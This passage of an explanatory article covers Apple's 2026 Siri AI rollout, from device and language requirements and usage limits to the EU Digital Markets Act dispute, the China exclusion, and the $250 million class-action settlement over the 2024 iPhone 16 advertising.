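| EU | No exclusion mentioned | Mac and Vision Pro only |
| China | No exclusion mentioned | Excluded at launch |
| Cost | Free | Free, but some features have usage limits |

The standard iPhone 15 and the 15 Plus are on neither list, although Apple was still selling them as current models when it gave the preview.

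### Features that need newer hardware

Apple's most capable on-device model, which keeps only part of its weights in memory at a time, needs one of these devices:

- an iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro or iPhone 17 Pro Max
- an iPad with an M4 chip or later and at least 12 GB of memory
- a Mac with an M3 chip or later and at least 12 GB of memory
- a Vision Pro with an M5 chip

A Mac needs both a recent enough chip and enough memory, so neither an M2 Mac with 32 GB nor an M3 Mac with 8 GB qualifies. The standard iPhone 17 is also missing from Apple's list of qualifying devices. Apple wrote the list before releasing the iPhone 18 Pro and the folding iPhone Duo, which presumably qualify.

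Apple names two features that older devices don't get:

- More expressive voices for Siri, with settings for their expressiveness and pace.
- More accurate dictation, which adds capital letters, punctuation and formatting as the user speaks. For the Vision Pro, Apple mentions the voices but not the dictation.

Apple gives these only as examples, so there may be others. It doesn't say that Siri answers questions better on newer devices, though a different model could easily make some difference. Gizmodo's reviewer had some of the best results with personal context, but used an iPhone Air, and an iPhone 16 may not do as well.

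None of the iPhones covered by the settlement can run the larger model, so their owners don't get the expressive voices or better dictation. Apple didn't promise either feature in its 2024 announcement.

### Languages and the beta label

Apple kept its 2024 promise to bring Apple Intelligence to more languages, but not the delayed Siri. Apple (2025) announced that support for French, German, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and simplified Chinese would arrive in April 2025. When it did, The Star's *Apple's AI suite expanded to new languages but new Siri still missing* (2025) reported that the update did not include the new Siri. French speakers, for example, could now have an email summarised but couldn't ask Siri to find one.

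Siri AI again started with English, on September 14, 2026. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reported that the 27.2 software updates added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on October 26. Apple classed support for these languages as beta too, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta Through 27.2 Updates* (2026). By November, Apple was testing iOS 27.3.

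Siri AI still lacks ten of the 16 languages that Apple Intelligence supports, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. German and Italian are probably the most noticeable gaps in Europe. A German speaker in Zurich, which is outside the EU, has had Apple Intelligence in German since April 2025 but has to use Siri AI in another language.

### Usage limits

In 2024 Apple described Apple Intelligence simply as free. It still doesn't charge for Siri AI, but in September 2026 it confirmed that some features would have usage limits because they rely on powerful server models. 9to5Mac reported that most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, would include more access.

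Apple didn't say in that announcement how many requests a user can make per day. Its Irish website warns that "Usage limits may apply" to writing with Siri and to creating a shortcut from a description. It has no such warning beside personal context or web answers, though these may also have limits. Neither the Irish page nor the June announcement mentions a waiting list.

These limits probably matter little to someone who asks Siri about a hotel booking twice a week, but they could affect someone who uses it to draft every email. Such a user can't tell from Apple's descriptions when Siri will stop writing drafts.

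### Why iPhones in the EU don't have Siri AI

The dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that restricts the largest technology platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies access to the same operating system features that its own services use, according to the European Commission's *Interoperability*. If Siri can read messages and start actions in apps on an iPhone, a rival such as ChatGPT must be able to do the same.

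The Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS as gatekeeper platforms, but not macOS or visionOS. This is why a user in Paris can ask a MacBook in French to find an old email, but can't ask an iPhone 16 to do the same.

Apple published *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) on the day of the June announcement. It argued that under regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the DMA, any AI system could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's continuing control. It cited research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

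Apple said it had designed an alternative, the Trusted System Agent, which would sit between a rival assistant and the iPhone and give the rival the same abilities as Siri AI more safely. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied the next day that the decision was Apple's alone and that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports his claim that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution. He said granting one would be like a police officer excusing a driver from the speed limit. Il Sole 24 Ore also quotes him as saying that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met the EU's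 standards.

Regnier is right that the law doesn't ban Siri AI, but the law attaches a condition that Apple says it can't yet meet safely. Apple would risk a large fine if it launched anyway. Its security concern is real, because a rival assistant with Siri's access would face the same prompt injection attacks.

But Apple's proposal undercuts part of its argument, because Apple believes the Trusted System Agent would let rivals use these features safely. The two sides seem to agree that safe access is possible, but they disagree about who should wait for it. If the 18 months had begun with the September release, some rivals might not have had full access until March 2028. By then many iPhone users would have settled on Siri. The Commission's approach avoids that head start by leaving those users with neither Siri AI nor a rival that has the same access.

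Article 6(7) also lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them. Requiring every assistant to ask before it sends money might qualify. Apple's statement describes the Trusted System Agent too briefly to show whether the agent would qualify, or whether rivals would get equal treatment.

Talks continued over the summer. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a June 30 video call between Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. In August, the Commission's account in its questions and answers on the subject was rather different from Apple's, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026). AppleInsider reported that EU users still had no access when the new languages arrived in October.

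This is the second such delay (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The first ended in April 2025, when iPhones and iPads in the EU received Apple Intelligence about half a year after American ones. Apple has not given a date for the end of the current delay.

Apple contradicted itself about whether EU users would get Siri AI on the Apple Watch. In its main June announcement, it said they would, but in its statement on the DMA, it said they wouldn't, because the watch needs an iPhone that has Siri AI. Apple's Irish website matches the DMA statement. The EU exclusion also prevents developers there from testing their apps with Siri AI on an iPhone or iPad.

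### China

Apple gave much less detail about China. In June it said that Siri AI and the other new Apple Intelligence features would be unavailable there while it worked through regulatory requirements, but it didn't name the requirements or suggest a date. The obstacle may be that China makes companies register generative AI services with its internet regulator before offering them to the public. Siri AI also doesn't yet support Chinese in any country, and most users in China would need it to.

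### The lawsuit over the 2024 advertising

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in a federal court in California on March 19, 2025, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). That was 12 days after Apple announced the delay. The court later combined the case with similar ones. The plaintiffs accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition over its promotion of the iPhone 16.

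Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle the lawsuit, about a month before it unveiled Siri AI. Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' reasons for settling, which included the risk posed by the timing of the features' eventual release. They didn't elaborate, but by the time of a trial, Apple could have told the jury that every phone covered by the lawsuit now had the new Siri, free of charge.

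Apple denied wrongdoing, as eWeek's *Apple’s $250M AI iPhone Settlement* notes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that the settlement is not an admission of liability and that the court has not ruled on the merits. So the case has not established whether Apple's advertising broke the law.

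### Who qualifies

The settlement covers US residents who bought any of seven iPhone models in the US between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025, for any purpose except resale. The models are the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max and the iPhone 16, 16e, 16 Plus, 16 Pro and 16 Pro Max. The period runs from the day of the preview to about three weeks after Apple announced the delay.

These dates and devices exclude many people who might feel that the promise was also made to them:

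| Purchase | Siri AI in late 2026 | Settlement payment |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16, Chicago, October 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| iPhone 15 Pro, Chicago, November 2023 | Yes | No, bought before the preview |
| iPhone 16, Chicago, May 2025 | Yes | No, bought after the period ended |
| M3 MacBook Air, Chicago, October 2024 | Yes | No, the settlement covers only iPhones |
| iPhone 16, Toronto, October 2024 | Yes | No, bought outside the US |
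| iPhone 16, Paris, October 2024 | No | No, bought outside the US |

The buyer in Paris has the strongest complaint of the six because they received neither the software nor the money. A person in Chicago who bought an iPhone 16 in 2024 and sold it a year later can still file a claim, but never had the promised Siri on that phone.

Buyers don't have to show that the advertising influenced them to belong to the class. Five of the plaintiffs objected that the settlement ignored large differences in the value of people's claims, and they suggested dividing the buyers into groups. The court disagreed, reasoning that the Siri features were worth the same on every eligible phone. It added that the objectors hadn't proposed such groups in their own lawsuit. The court's reasoning about value makes sense if the payment is for a missing feature, but it is less convincing if buyers are being paid for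 being misled, since one person may have bought the phone for Siri while another had never heard of the preview.

### How much each buyer will get

The settlement's starting payment is $25 per phone, with a cap of $95, and the final amount depends on how many people claim. In November, lawyers told the court that, based on the claims so far, claimants would probably receive at least $61 per phone (MacRumors, *Siri AI Settlement*, 2026). The estimate assumes no sharp rise in claims before the deadline (Lake, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, 2026).

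A rough calculation shows what these amounts imply. The lawyers' fees come out of the fund first, and the court won't set them until the final hearing. The developer Manton Reece, quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, wrote that 25% is common in such cases. That would be $62.5 million, leaving $187.5 million before other costs:

- At $25 each, the money would cover 7.5 million phones.
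- At $61 each, it would cover about 3.1 million.
- At $95 each, it would cover about 2 million.

The November estimate therefore suggests far fewer claims than the $25 figure did. In July, the court thought payments were unlikely to approach the cap because it expected the notices to reach many buyers.

Tsai doubted that $25 would much console someone who really had bought an $800 phone for features that never shipped, but he wasn't sure what would be better. Apple could have let people return their phones, though after several months most would no longer have had their old ones. Even $61 is less than 8% of $800. For a buyer who kept the phone, getting Siri AI two years late is probably worth more than the payment.

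### Claims and court approval

Claims are due by December 21, 2026. AARP explains that people can file online with the ID and PIN from their notice, or with the phone's serial number if they didn't receive a notice. Businesses can claim too. Anyone who neither files a claim nor opts out in writing gets no money and still gives up the right to sue Apple over these claims.

The settlement still needs final approval. In its July order the court scheduled the hearing for September 29, 2027, but Sina's *苹果Siri AI集体诉讼和解案“最终批准听证会”定于明年2月* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, gives February 2027. Payments follow 60 days after the settlement takes effect, so buyers are unlikely to receive anything before the spring of 2027. An appeal could delay them further.

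Shareholders are also suing Apple, alleging that it misled investors about when the Siri features would arrive. Top Class Actions' *Apple agrees to $250M settlement over claims it overhyped iPhone AI features* reports that the consumer settlement doesn't resolve these lawsuits. If one of them goes to trial, internal records of how well the software worked in June 2024 could become public.
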